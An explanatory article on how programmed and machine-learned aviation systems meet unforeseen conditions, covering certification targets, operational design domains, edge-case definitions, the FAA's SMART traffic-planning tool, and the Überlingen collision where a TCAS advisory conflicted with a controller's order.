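# How AI systems in aviation handle unexpected situations, and why edge cases are hard to certify

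## Automation, learned systems and safety approval in aviation

Automation in aviation means the equipment, on board and on the ground, that flies aircraft, warns crews and plans traffic without a person directing each step. Most of it follows rules that engineers wrote in advance. In recent years, manufacturers and air traffic agencies have started to add artificial intelligence (AI), mainly machine learning, in which a program learns its behaviour from example data. Both kinds of equipment sometimes encounter conditions that nobody designed them for, such as contradictory orders or a storm unlike any in the records. Engineers use the term "edge cases" for rare situations that need specific design attention.

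Aviation authorities approve safety-critical equipment only after its maker has shown that dangerous failures will be extremely rare. Edge cases make this hard to show because no maker can list them all beforehand or collect many examples of them. Machine learning makes it even harder because a learned system has no written rules to inspect.

### Who decides what in a flight

The captain of an airliner has the final say over the flight and may depart from a rule or an instruction in an emergency. Air traffic controllers assign headings, altitudes and speeds to keep aircraft apart, a task they call separation. Traffic managers work further ahead, often before departure. They delay or reroute flights so that no airport or block of airspace receives more than its controllers can handle.

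The autopilot reaches and holds targets, such as an altitude of 35,000 feet, that the crew enters or a flight management computer takes from the stored route. If its sensors disagree, or the aircraft leaves the range of conditions the autopilot can handle, it usually disconnects and the crew has to fly by hand, sometimes with little warning.

The airborne collision avoidance system is a backup to all of these. Most airliners carry a type called TCAS II. It works independently of the controllers by interrogating the transponders of nearby aircraft. When it computes a risk of collision, it issues a resolution advisory, which is an order to the pilots to climb, descend or hold a vertical speed. Pilots must follow it even when a controller has told them to do something else.

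### Programmed and learned systems

TCAS II is programmed with rules that people wrote. Roughly, it estimates the time until closest approach by dividing the distance to the other aircraft by the closing speed, then compares the result with a threshold of 15 to 35 seconds that depends on altitude. Two jets 8 nautical miles apart and closing at 960 knots have 30 seconds. At cruising altitude that is under the threshold, so if the vertical gap is also too small, TCAS II advises a climb or a descent. If both aircraft carry TCAS II, the systems exchange messages so that one aircraft climbs and the other descends. An engineer can trace any advisory back to the rule that produced it, but the rule may still be wrong for an encounter that its designers never considered, and TCAS II will apply it anyway.

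Some tasks resist this treatment. Nobody has managed to write down which patterns of pixels make up a runway in every light and season, so a landing aid that locates the runway in a camera image is normally a learned system: engineers fit its behaviour to data by training. They collect thousands of images and mark the runway in each. They feed the images to a neural network, a long calculation with a great many adjustable numbers called parameters. At first the answers are useless. The training program measures the error on the images, works out which small change to each parameter would reduce it, makes the changes and repeats. With images x₁ to xₙ, marked positions y₁ to yₙ and a network f with parameters θ, training looks for a θ that makes this average small:

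(1/n) · Σ error( f(xᵢ; θ), yᵢ )

The sum contains no definition of a runway, so the network may depend on the painted numbers or on the grass on either side, and the engineers may not know which.

A small error on the training images is little evidence that a network will work on new ones, because a network with enough parameters can fit the training images and no others. Engineers therefore test the network on images held back from training. Generalisation means adequate performance on inputs that were not used in training but come from the same conditions as the training images.

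Testing on held-back images shows only how the network performs under the same conditions. Suppose that every image, held back or not, was taken on a clear day. The network could pass its test easily and then fail over a snow-covered runway. This is distribution shift, a difference between the conditions a model was trained on and those it meets in use. The held-back images can't reveal the problem because they have the same gap as the training images. The network will also produce a position for any image, even one with no runway in it, unless engineers add a way to catch such cases.

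(Learned systems are not necessarily unpredictable in the everyday sense. If engineers freeze the parameters before use, the same image can give the same answer every time, as with TCAS II. What they lack is a rule that explains the answer.)

### How authorities approve equipment

A new aircraft type and its safety-critical equipment need approval from an authority, which is the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) in the United States and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) in the European Union. The company seeking approval, called the applicant, has to produce the evidence. The authority agrees with the applicant on which rules apply and what will count as showing compliance, then reviews the results and may witness tests.

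At the centre of the evidence is the safety assessment. The applicant lists what each system does and asks how each function could go wrong, whether by stopping or by giving a wrong output that nobody notices. A harmful effect on the aircraft or its occupants is a failure condition, and the applicant grades it by severity. A false pitch and bank reading on both pilots' main displays, for example, counts as catastrophic, because a crew in cloud could follow it into the ground. The grade then fixes how rare the condition has to be. For large aeroplanes the scale is roughly this:

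| Failure condition | Typical effect | Target rate per flight hour | Assurance level |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Catastrophic | Multiple deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | 10⁻⁹ | A |
| Hazardous | Large loss of safety margin, crew too burdened to work reliably, serious or fatal injury to a few occupants | 10⁻⁷ | B |
| Major | Significant loss of margin or extra work for the crew, possible injuries | 10⁻⁵ | C |
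| Minor | Slight loss of margin or slight extra work | 10⁻³ | D |
| No safety effect | None | None | E |

The strictest figure comes from a rough calculation. Accident history suggested that there was about one serious accident per million flight hours and that aircraft system failures caused about a tenth of these, which gives 10⁻⁷ per hour. Regulators then assumed, admittedly arbitrarily, that an airliner has about a hundred possible catastrophic failure conditions. Dividing 10⁻⁷ equally among them gives 10⁻⁹ per hour for each, or one occurrence in a billion hours, which is about 114,000 years of continuous flight.

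Designers cannot expect a single component to be that reliable, so they combine several. If either of two channels can do a job, and each fails about once in 100,000 hours, the chance of losing both in the same hour is about 10⁻⁵ × 10⁻⁵ = 10⁻¹⁰. This multiplication is valid only if the channels fail independently. Two channels that run the same software do not, because an input that triggers an error in the code will trigger it in both.

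Software does not wear out, so it has no failure rate in the sense that a pump does. A program with an error gives the wrong answer whenever the triggering input occurs and the right answer otherwise, so its probability of failure depends on how often that input occurs, which is usually unknown. Authorities therefore ask applicants to meet a set level of rigour in development, called the assurance level, rather than to estimate the probability of software errors. The level runs from A, the most rigorous, to E, and depends on the worst failure condition to which an error in the item could contribute. A design with independent backups can sometimes justify a lower level for one of its parts. Higher levels require more reviews and tests, and people who did not write the code must do more of the checking. Level A reflects a judgement that few dangerous errors survive this scrutiny, not a measured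 failure probability of 10⁻⁹.

This scheme depends on written requirements. Engineers break a requirement for the aircraft down into requirements for systems, then for software, and test the code against them. Learned systems fit this process badly. In a paper for a September 2026 conference of Asia-Pacific aviation authorities, EASA (2026) noted that requirements broken down this way may not fully describe how learned systems behave, and that nobody can separate a model's behaviour from the data and learning process behind it. EASA also warned of their sensitivity to changes in operating context and data quality (distribution shift). An applicant can still review and test the software that runs a network line by line, which shows that the computer does the arithmetic correctly but not whether the parameters are any good.

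Approval works differently for air traffic systems on the ground. In the United States, the FAA buys and operates these systems and assesses their safety through the internal procedures of its Air Traffic Organization. No separate authority has to accept evidence from an outside applicant.

### Where learned systems stand in late 2026

EASA sorts AI by how the work divides between the system and the person using it:

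| EASA level | What the AI does |
| --- | --- |
| 0: Non-decisional information automation | Gathers and analyses information, with no direct user interaction and no link to a decision |
| 1: Augmentation and assistance | Helps a person to gather information, analyse it or decide |
| 2: Cooperation or collaboration | Decides or acts automatically under human oversight |
| 3: Advanced automation | Operates with little or no human intervention in real time |

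These levels have no failure rates attached and do not correspond to assurance levels A to E. A level 1 assistant can matter a great deal if pilots have no other way to check its display. EASA applies the same reasoning to AI tools in approved organisations. A tool may need no qualification if someone fully and independently verifies its output, but it needs qualification if people rely on that output unchecked in safety-related work.

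EASA expects near-term uses of learned systems to be incremental. Companies and agencies are exploring their use to assist aircrew and controllers, support drone operations, predict maintenance needs and analyse safety data. EASA's guidance limits how critical their functions can be. As a result, most recorded accidents involving automation involve programmed systems rather than learned ones.

The most prominent use of AI in American air traffic management is SMART (Strategic Management of Airspace, Routes and Trajectories), which the FAA uses to plan traffic. According to the FAA's *MODERN SKIES* (2026), a press release of 22 June, the agency awarded the company Air Space Intelligence a contract for two products: a new data backbone for the FAA's national command center, and SMART, an enhancement within it. The often-quoted price of $875 million over 12 years covers both products. The FAA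 complained that the existing arrangement reacts to bottlenecks after they form, and that staff have to gather weather, schedules and airport capacity from separate screens and spreadsheets.

SMART combines about 200 streams of such data and predicts where too many flights will converge. The FAA's fact sheet, *Strategic Management of Airspace, Routes, and Trajectories (SMART)*, describes the system as a planning layer alongside existing systems and attributes the predictions to AI, but doesn't name the models. Predicting from past data is a typical use of learned systems, but it is unclear how much of SMART is learned and how much is programmed. Before the launch, Daleo reported in *FAA’s AI-Powered Air Traffic Management System Could Debut in September* that officials would start with en route airspace at 24,000 feet and above and hoped to forecast conditions up to six months ahead.

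The FAA put SMART into use on 21 September 2026 for the airspace around three Washington-area airports: Reagan National, Dulles and Baltimore/Washington. On 10 November it extended the system to all 22 US en route centers. According to *FAA Expands AI-Assisted Traffic Management Nationwide* (Ryan, 2026), specialists in Washington analyse the system's output and forward scheduling proposals to the command center in Warrenton, Virginia. The center sends them to individual facilities, where local managers decide whether to act on them. Controllers still separate the aircraft. SMART would be at about level 1 on EASA's scale, although EASA has no authority over the FAA.

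The FAA reported that in its first seven weeks SMART helped to reroute 180 flights, fewer than four a day, and saved each an average of 10 minutes and nearly 80 gallons of fuel. ABC News' *Questions around FAA's new SMART AI system* (2026) describes one flight, from Tampa to Dallas, that saved 42 minutes. Some of the expected benefit is in routing flights around storms. The FAA now closes large rectangles of airspace around bad weather, and SMART is supposed to show more of the storm's real shape, including gaps that aircraft could safely use. The reported results measure efficiency in one region over one autumn, and they do not show how accurate the predictions are in rare conditions. A route through a gap between storms depends more on a correct forecast than a route around the whole rectangle does.

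In a letter of 9 October, members of Congress asked the FAA to pause SMART, saying they had seen no safety evaluation or test report (Office of Rep. Ocasio-Cortez, 2026). They had also heard that frontline staff learned of the rollout only days beforehand or not at all. They asked which models SMART uses and how it performs in severe weather, with degraded data and during outages. They also asked whether the Transportation Department had applied a White House memorandum that classes AI in traffic control systems as high-impact and so requires advance testing, independent review and operator training. The lawmakers understood the Washington launch to be the start of a 90-day evaluation, which would have run to about 20 December, but the national expansion came after 50 days.

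A second letter, dated 13 October, asked the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, to examine the software. Its signatories feared that SMART might "hallucinate safety-critical information", ABC News reported. Hallucination is mainly a fault of language models, and the functions the FAA describes are traffic forecasts, so this worry looks weaker than those about testing. Representative Don Beyer of Virginia, who had been sceptical, said that a conversation with the FAA's administrator had eased some of his concerns, according to *Transportation works to ease fears about new AI air traffic control tool* (Graham, 2026).

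The government's main answer is that controllers make the decisions, a point Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy has stressed. He has also called SMART essentially "dumb AI", as reported in The Jerusalem Post's *US lawmakers raise alarm at national use of FAA AI aviation tool*. The separation of the systems partly supports him. SMART has no connection to STARS or ERAM, the programmed systems that show controllers the positions of aircraft, so a bad forecast cannot change where an aircraft appears on a controller's screen. A bad forecast would more likely have an indirect effect, by leaving too many flights in a sector on a stormy afternoon and giving the controller too much to do.

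Human review guards against this only if the reviewers can tell a bad recommendation from a good one and are free to reject it. The October letter cited automation bias, the well-documented tendency of people, especially when overworked, to rely too much on automated advice. EASA likewise holds that having a human "in the loop" is not enough. It is also unclear who may reject a recommendation. Klawans (2026), in *Concerns fly as AI is integrated into air traffic control*, relayed a description of SMART's output as advice that controllers can heed or ignore, but according to Ryan, the local managers choose. The lawmakers asked whether a controller can override a recommendation that managers have already accepted.

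Three days after the expansion, on 13 November, the FAA halted departures nationwide for more than four hours. Radar data and radio links had become unreliable while more than 3,500 aircraft were in the air. Two news accounts described the cause, and neither involved a learned system. Ryan (2026) reported in *FAA Rules Out SMART AI System as Cause of Nationwide Ground Stop* that officials blamed overloaded switches and routers in old telecommunications equipment, and that Duffy ruled out any role for SMART. In *FAA lifts nationwide ground stop that disrupted thousands of flights* (2026), CBS News cited sources who said a network update had triggered the system crash.

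At least 827 flights had diverted by early evening that day, and airlines then had to reposition aircraft and crews. The previous nationwide stop was in January 2023. If SMART's forecasts come from a model trained on past traffic, the model has had very few such days to learn from, and traffic managers need good forecasts most when they are restarting the system.

Twenty-four House Democrats wrote to the FAA again on 24 November. According to Ryan (2026), in *Lawmakers Question FAA’s Nationwide AI Rollout*, they set a deadline of 30 November and asked for the data the agency had used to validate SMART and the safeguards that would keep air traffic control running if the software failed. They also raised reports of retaliation against employees who had questioned the pace of the rollout. The FAA declined to comment publicly and said it would answer the lawmakers directly.

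## What counts as an edge case

Whether a day like 13 November is an edge case for SMART depends on which conditions its designers meant it to handle. For machine-learning systems in aviation, engineers try to write these conditions down before they collect training data. *Data-centric Operational Design Domain Characterization for Machine Learning-based Aeronautical Products* (Kaakai, Adibhatla and colleagues, 2023) sets out a detailed scheme for defining them, as groundwork for an industry standard on certifying AI.

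### From operational domain to operational design domain

The operational domain is all the foreseeable conditions in which a whole system should work. For an aircraft, it includes the flight envelope, the combinations of altitude and speed at which the aircraft may fly. Engineers describe a domain by listing its parameters, the permitted range of each and, where it matters, how often each value occurs. Some parameters are environmental, such as wind, dust or the brightness of a camera image. Others are operational, such as altitude or pitch angle. Others cover the system's health, such as whether it has to keep working after a sensor fails.

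A single component rarely has to handle the whole operational domain. The part that engineers assign to it is its operational design domain (ODD). *Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation* (Werner, Christensen et al., 2026) notes that the car industry, which coined the term, uses it for the conditions of the whole vehicle. In a learned system, engineers define one ODD for the model, usually a trained network, and another for the "constituent", which is the model plus the processing that prepares its inputs and adjusts its outputs. The model's ODD is often smaller, though engineers sometimes make an ODD larger than necessary to gain robustness.

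Kaakai and colleagues illustrate the cutting down with an imaginary learned component for take-off, using only two parameters, altitude and Mach number (the aircraft's speed divided by the local speed of sound). The component covers the bottom of the flight envelope, from Mach 0 to 0.4 (about 265 knots at sea level) and from −1,300 to 15,000 feet. They then suppose that there are too few recordings of take-offs below sea level to train on, so they restrict the model inside the component to 0 feet and above. The rest of the component has to recognise a take-off from below sea level and keep it away from the model. The model therefore could not be used at Amsterdam's Schiphol airport, which is about 11 feet below sea level.

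The speed limit is also a problem because heavy cargo aircraft can exceed Mach 0.4 during take-off. Either the designers excluded these aircraft on purpose, or they missed a requirement and will discover this in service. In the second case, the constituent actually operates at speeds up to Mach 0.5.

| Domain | Mach number | Altitude in feet |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Constituent, as specified | 0 to 0.4 | −1,300 to 15,000 |
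| Model | 0 to 0.4 | 0 to 15,000 |
| Constituent, as operated with heavy cargo aircraft | 0 to 0.5 | −1,300 to 15,000 |

None of these domains is a full rectangle on a graph of speed against altitude. The corner at Mach 0 and 15,000 feet is missing because no runway is that high, so no aircraft stands still there before take-off. EASA likewise allows the range of one parameter to depend on the value of another.

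### Sorting the data

Once the boundaries are fixed, Kaakai and colleagues sort data points by where they lie:

| Category | Meaning | Take-off example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nominal | Inside the domain, away from its limits, and correct | Mach 0.2 at 5,000 ft |
| Edge case in the strict sense | Exactly one parameter at its permitted limit | Mach 0.1 at 0 ft, for the model |
| Feasible corner case | Several parameters at their limits, in a combination that belongs to the intended use | Mach 0.4 at 0 ft, for the model |
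| Infeasible corner case | Several parameters at their limits, in a combination outside the intended use | Mach 0 at 15,000 ft |
| Outlier | Outside the domain | Mach 0.35 at 20,000 ft |
| Inlier | Looks permitted only because of an error in handling the data | The same outlier, recorded as 2,000 ft |
| Novelty | Looks permitted only because the list of parameters is incomplete | Mach 0.3 at 14,000 ft in unusually warm air |

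(Their formal definition of a corner case requires only "at least one" parameter at its limit, which would make every strict edge case a corner case as well. A later passage requires two or more, and only that reading keeps the categories apart.)

The model must behave correctly on nominal points, edge cases and feasible corner cases. Outliers should never reach it. Inliers and novelties are harder to detect because both look like ordinary data. A comparison with an independent altimeter may expose the inlier in the table. A novelty passes every check on the listed parameters because it differs in a parameter that is not listed. A later check can sometimes catch its effect if the model's output leaves the permitted range.

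The case in the table is novel because the designers ignored air temperature. Sound travels faster in warm air, so the same true airspeed gives a lower Mach number, and the model responds as if the aircraft were at Mach 0.225 rather than 0.3. The numbers are only illustrative, because the speed of sound grows with the square root of absolute temperature and a change that large would need air at about 190 °C. Air 20 °C warmer than standard would lower Mach 0.3 to about 0.29. The effect is real, though, and warm air also reduces lift and engine thrust, which matters more at take-off than the Mach number does.

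A point's category depends on the component it is judged against. For example, Mach 0.4 at −1,300 feet is an outlier for the model, whose domain stops at sea level, but a feasible corner case for the constituent as specified, because both parameters are at their limits. If heavy cargo aircraft extend the constituent's domain to Mach 0.5, only the altitude is still at a limit, and the same point becomes an edge case in the strict sense. Similarly, Mach 0.1 at 0 feet is a strict edge case for the model and nominal for the constituent. An applicant who reports having tested all the edge cases therefore has to specify the component.

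EASA uses the same words differently. In its guidance, an edge case is a situation in which one parameter has a rare value, and a corner case is one in which at least two do. Defining edge cases by rarity can give different results from defining them by limits. Every take-off starts from a standstill, so Mach 0 is at the limit of the range but is not rare, and tests of rare values would not single it out. A take-off from a runway at 12,000 feet is rare but well inside the limits, so tests at the limits would miss it. An applicant would be wise to run both kinds of test. The wording may still change, since EASA (2026) put a new issue of the guidance out for comment until 12 August.

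### The looser meaning in self-driving cars

*Edge Case Detection in Automated Driving* (Rahmani, Rieder et al., 2024) reports that developers of self-driving cars have no agreed definition of an edge case. It defines one as a novel or rare situation that needs specific design attention. A "rare" situation still occurs often enough in a full-scale fleet to be a problem. Most pilots will never meet an event that happens once in a million flight hours, but airlines that fly ten million hours a year can expect about ten of them annually. "Novel" covers new things that soon become common, such as electric scooters when they first appeared on the roads.

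The review also cites a distinction in which a corner case is a combination of conditions that are each normal, such as moderate rain, a bend, dense traffic and a car that brakes suddenly. Under the aviation scheme, this combination would be nominal, not a corner case or even an edge case in the strict sense, unless one of those parameters was at its limit.

Schmidt, Körner and Günnemann (2025), in *A Machine Learning Perspective on Automated Driving Corner Cases*, object to using any list of difficult scenarios. One earlier list counts a traffic jam as an anomaly, although some automated cars on sale operate only in traffic jams. They propose calling an input a corner case if its probability under the training data is close to zero. Fog is then a corner case for a model trained on clear days until developers add foggy images to the training data.

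An advantage of this definition is that developers can estimate it from data. However, it doesn't account for danger, and adding some foggy images doesn't guarantee that the model will handle fog. It also leaves out risks that aren't in the image, such as a child who might step out from behind a parked car. Schmidt and colleagues acknowledge this and group such cases separately.

The strict aviation definition is useful for certification because an authority can compare an applicant's tests with a written boundary. The looser definition depends on somebody judging that a situation needs attention, but it includes dangerous situations that the boundary leaves out.

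### Three kinds of unexpectedness

Designers can be surprised by a parameter they listed, one they didn't list, or interactions among several parties that are each behaving normally. These cases need different remedies.

The easiest kind of edge case to list is **a known parameter at its limit**. *Towards On-Board Implementation of ML-Based Helicopter Weight Estimator* (Valot, Mechouche and colleagues, 2026) describes a machine-learning system developed at Airbus Helicopters that estimates a helicopter's take-off weight, which no on-board sensor measures. Its inputs are 14 flight parameters, including speed, altitude and engine power, each with a lower and an upper limit, so engineers can list all 28 limits. They can also exclude regions within those limits where data are sparse or the model performs badly, and programmed rules then mark estimates there as invalid.

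A model can meet its accuracy requirements and still work poorly near its limits. The average error on the test data must stay below 3% of the helicopter's maximum take-off weight. Suppose 1% of the test samples lie near a limit and have an average error of 30%, while the rest have an average error of 2.7%. The overall average is 0.01 × 30 + 0.99 × 2.7 = 2.97%, so the model passes. A second requirement, on how much of the variation in weight the model explains, is also calculated over the whole test set. Applicants therefore need separate results for samples near the limits, and even those would not reveal every weakness. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) gives the example of a model that failed to learn one traffic sign, although the sign was inside its domain.

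Narrowing the domain solves only part of the problem, because the helicopter can still take off in the excluded conditions, and the crew then has to do without the estimate. A limit can also be wrong, as it was for the cargo aircraft. But since speed is a listed parameter, a simple check would at least detect Mach 0.45 the first time it occurred.

Suppose the ODD of the landing aid that finds a runway in a camera image specifies brightness, contrast and blur, but nobody thought of snow. A thin layer of snow could hide the runway markings while all three parameters stay within their ranges. It is unclear whether this is a novelty, which is defined as a point that a better description would have excluded. If the designers had thought of snow, they might have decided to include it and collected snowy images. The category depends on a decision that nobody made, so engineers can apply it only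 after they discover the missing parameter.

Nobody can list novelties in advance, because once engineers name a parameter, they can measure it, give it a range and train for it, and it is no longer a source of novelties. To prove that a list has no gaps, they would need a complete list to compare it with. Werner and colleagues call a domain complete only if it includes every safety-relevant attribute, and assume that any attribute missing from it has no effect. They require developers to validate this assumption, but developers can check it only for attributes that somebody has thought of. Werner and colleagues also consider a single list for all aviation uses infeasible. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) similarly describes listing every conceivable driving situation as impossible.

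An edge case can occur even when engineers know the range of every input, because the correct answer can depend on something the inputs don't measure. The model that estimates the helicopter's weight uses only 14 measured parameters, each with a known range. If ice formed on the rotor blades, the helicopter would need more power to lift the same weight. The 14 values could all look ordinary, and the model would probably estimate too high a weight.

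Learned systems are more exposed to this problem than most programmed ones because of the tasks engineers use them for. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026) points out that developers mostly turn to machine learning when they can't specify the operational domain well, as with the runway images.

**An edge case can arise from an interaction between parties who each behave normally.** VerticalCAS is a collision avoidance design that researchers use to test neural networks. *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems* (Stefani, Christensen and colleagues, 2026) defines its operational design domain (ODD) with five parameters: the altitude difference between the two aircraft, the vertical speed of each, the time to closest approach, and the previous advisory. All five could be well within their ranges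 when the system correctly advises a climb, just as a controller, also following normal procedure, tells the crew to descend. The situation is normal for both the system and the controller, but the crew has two contradictory orders, as one crew did before the 2002 collision over Überlingen.

None of Kaakai and colleagues' categories describes this situation, because each applies to the data that one component receives. Dividing the operational domain into ODDs makes this gap easy to miss, because each component gets its own set of conditions and a conflict between two components may belong to neither set. Kaakai and colleagues leave hazards that emerge from interactions between several learned components to future work. The combination of rain, bend, traffic and braking is closer to this situation, but it consists mostly of circumstances rather than decisions by different parties.

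Interactions among pilots, controllers and automated systems are hard to list in advance as parameters. After an accident, designers can always add a condition such as "the controller has given an opposite order". Before the accident, they would have to consider what each party might do, in what order and with what delay, and how the others would respond, which soon produces too many sequences to test. Pilots and controllers also change their habits when new equipment arrives, so a list based on how they work today may be wrong once the equipment is in service. Simulation can find some bad combinations, but only among the parties and behaviours that somebody included in it.

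### Domains written by experts and domains derived from data

Experts usually write the operational design domain (ODD). In Werner and colleagues' method, they fill in a table that starts with three groups of attributes: fixed surroundings, environmental conditions such as weather, and moving elements, including the aircraft itself. Each entry marks a condition as included or excluded. For the learned component, they add operating parameters from the rest of the system, with the expected distribution of each value and, where possible, the sensor that supplies it. They develop the table from written scenarios, compare it with existing standards and have specialists review it. In a trial on a collision avoidance system that uses neural networks, the method produced a more detailed ODD than earlier attempts had.

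An expert can exclude a dangerous condition that has never occurred in the data. Experts are less good at describing how parameters depend on one another, particularly when weather is involved. Christensen, Köster and colleagues (2026), in *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data*, therefore start from recordings. Each recorded state is a point in a space with one dimension per parameter. Around each point xᵢ they place a smooth bump αᵢ, which equals 1 at the point and falls towards 0 with distance. They then combine the N bumps into one score for any new state x:

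α(x) = 1 − (1 − α₁(x)) · (1 − α₂(x)) · … · (1 − α_N(x))

If two nearby recordings each contribute 0.6 and the others contribute nothing, the score is 1 − 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.84. The state counts as inside the domain if its score reaches a threshold. Bumps are wider where recordings lie close together and narrower around isolated ones, so a single odd recording doesn't bring a large region into the domain. The developers choose what share of valid states they are willing to reject, and the method uses held-back recordings to set the threshold accordingly. If they also have examples of states that are definitely outside the domain, the method shrinks the most influential bumps until those examples score below a chosen maximum.

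Christensen and colleagues tried this on the vertical and horizontal parts of a collision avoidance system whose true domain they already knew. They tested each on a million artificial states, some spread evenly across and slightly beyond the permitted ranges and others close to recorded states. With a threshold intended to reject 10% of valid states like those in the recordings, the results were:

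| | Vertical | Horizontal |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Recorded states used | 622,110 | 385,925 |
| Test states that were truly inside the domain | 78.9% | 73.8% |
| Accepted states that were truly inside | Over 99% | Over 99% |
| States truly inside that the method accepted | 59.2% | 46.1% |

The derived domain rarely included anything it shouldn't have, but it left out about half of what it should have included, because the recordings didn't cover large parts of the true domain. In service, the rejection rate could be closer to the intended 10% if flights resembled the recordings. Even 10% seems far too high for a collision avoidance system, although developers could choose a lower rate and accept a looser boundary.

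The method did much better than the obvious alternative, which is to draw the tightest boundary without dents or holes around all the recordings. In a separate test, the researchers declared one region of the vertical system's domain off limits and removed its recordings. The simple boundary wrongly accepted 54.7% of test points from that region. The method wrongly accepted 4.2%, or 0.55% when it also received examples from the region.

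These results concern the shape of the domain, which is only part of what experts have to get right. Christensen and colleagues stress that the recordings show where aircraft have flown, not where it is safe to fly. The derived domain would therefore include a dangerous state that crews often flew through unharmed, and exclude a harmless one that nobody recorded. They also did not test what happens when conditions in service differ from those in the recordings, or when a state is mislabelled.

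The method also works only with the parameters that someone chose to record. If air temperature is missing from the recordings, hot and cold take-offs at the same speed and altitude fall on the same point, and recording more flights will not separate them. Christensen and colleagues present their method as a supplement to expert judgement. Experts must still choose the parameters and exclude known dangers, but they can use the recordings to correct their guesses about which combinations occur.

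## When instructions conflict

Experts and recordings can both miss a conflict between two parties who are each doing their job. A well-documented example is the mid-air collision near Überlingen, in southern Germany, on 1 July 2002, which killed all 71 people on board the two aircraft. Both carried TCAS II, a programmed collision avoidance system, and investigators found no sign of a malfunction in either system. One crew followed its TCAS resolution advisory, and the other followed an air traffic controller's instructions.

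### The Überlingen collision

Germany's accident investigation bureau, the BFU, reconstructed the last minutes from flight recorders, radio and radar recordings, and the memory of one aircraft's TCAS computer, which also held data about the other aircraft. Its *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004) describes a Boeing 757 freighter with two pilots flying north from Italy to Brussels, and a Tupolev Tu-154 with 69 people on board flying west from Moscow to Barcelona. Both were at 36,000 feet, and their paths crossed at a right angle.

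A single controller in Zurich was responsible for both aircraft. He was working at two screens and on two radio frequencies while his colleague rested, a practice that managers had tolerated for years. Technicians had put the radar system into a reduced mode for maintenance, which removed the visual conflict warning from his screen. The direct telephone lines were also down, so controllers in Karlsruhe, who had seen the danger, tried and failed eleven times to reach him. He had to order a descent by 21:33:49 UTC to keep the aircraft the required 7 nautical miles apart. He was dealing with a delayed Airbus on the other frequency and gave the order a minute late.

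| Time (UTC) | Boeing | Tupolev | Distance (nautical miles) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 21:34:42 | Traffic advisory | Traffic advisory | 9.9 |
| 21:34:49 | Level | Controller begins to order a fast descent to 35,000 ft | 8.5 |
| 21:34:56 | Resolution advisory: descend | Pilot starts down; resolution advisory: climb | 7.1 |
| 21:34:58 | Pilot disconnects the autopilot and starts down | Descending | 6.7 |
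| 21:35:03 | Descending | Controller repeats the order | 5.7 |
| 21:35:10 | Advisory: increase descent | Descending | 4.3 |
| 21:35:19 | Crew reports "TCAS descent"; controller doesn't hear it | Descending | 2.5 |
| 21:35:24 | Descending | Advisory: increase climb | 1.5 |
| 21:35:32 | Collision at 34,890 ft | Collision at 34,890 ft | 0 |

A traffic advisory only warns the crew to look for another aircraft. The Tupolev's resolution advisory came seven seconds after the controller began speaking, just as the pilot pushed the control column forward. The copilot, who had no assigned duties on the flight, pointed out that the TCAS instruction was to climb. The instructor in command replied that the controller was guiding them down. The pilot then pulled back slightly and the descent stopped steepening, but a second later the controller repeated his order and the crew continued down.

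The controller also told the crew that the other aircraft was to their right at 36,000 feet. It was to their left and already descending, but his radar updated only every 12 seconds and did not yet show the descent clearly. Thinking he had solved the problem, he turned back to the Airbus. The Tupolev's crew had seen the Boeing's lights, but at night, with the aircraft closing at about 710 knots, neither crew could judge the other's height or distance until the last few seconds.

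The BFU could not establish why the instructor chose the controller's order over TCAS's. He may have trusted controllers greatly, or doubted that TCAS allowed him to disregard an instruction. He may not have known that TCAS normally gives the other aircraft the opposite order. The BFU believes the crew would have followed TCAS if the controller had not spoken first.

The direction of the advisories was nearly a matter of chance. TCAS directed the Boeing to descend because it was about 50 feet lower than the Tupolev, but each aircraft's altitude reading was accurate only to within 25 feet. With slightly different errors, TCAS could have directed the Tupolev to descend and the Boeing to climb, which would have matched the controller's order.

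### What the manuals required

The Tupolev's operations manual supported both following TCAS and following the controller. One passage prohibited any manoeuvre contrary to a TCAS resolution advisory. Another described lookout and obedience to controllers as the most important means of avoiding a collision, with TCAS as an additional aid.

The international documents were no clearer. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United Nations agency that sets worldwide standards, warned against manoeuvring opposite to an advisory, but did so in a volume of mainly technical specifications. Its operating procedures left pilots to use their "best judgement and full authority" to resolve a conflict. The manufacturer's guide required pilots to follow an advisory even when it conflicted with a clearance, yet it also described TCAS as a "backup" to air traffic control. A reader could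 take this to mean that TCAS mattered only when no controller was available. Europe's Joint Aviation Authorities told pilots in a leaflet to follow the advisory in exactly this situation, but the leaflet had no legal force for either aircraft.

Training had not prepared either crew for conflicting instructions. The Tupolev's pilots had passed a TCAS course but had never practised with the system on a simulator. The Boeing's pilots had done simulator exercises, but none included a controller who ordered the opposite of an advisory.

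The BFU saw no real contradiction, because TCAS takes priority once it issues a resolution advisory. This correctly describes the design, but it was little help to a crew whose manual gave a different impression. The BFU also listed the incomplete and partly contradictory regulations among the causes.

In *Review of the BFU Überlingen Accident Report*, a study for the European air traffic organisation EUROCONTROL, Johnson (2004) agreed that the BFU's recommendations covered the causes it had named, but criticised the bureau for offering few insights into how to assess the risks of such maintenance beforehand. He also found that the Swiss organisations had missed chances to learn from two earlier near misses with similarities to the accident. A rule about which instruction to follow in the last 40 seconds would not have addressed either problem.

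### The 2001 near-collision and the precedence rule

The conflict had already occurred in Japan on 31 January 2001. A trainee controller meant to tell a Japan Airlines DC-10, level at 37,000 feet, to descend, but mistakenly gave the order to a Japan Airlines 747 climbing nearby. TCAS advised the 747 to climb, but its captain obeyed the controller and descended. The DC-10's crew followed TCAS and also descended. The trainee's supervisor then tried to tell the 747, flight 907, to climb, but she called "JAL 957", a flight that did not exist.

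It was daylight, and the 747's crew saw the other aircraft in time to avoid it. The two passed about 135 metres apart. The manoeuvre injured 100 people on the 747, but all 677 on the two aircraft survived.

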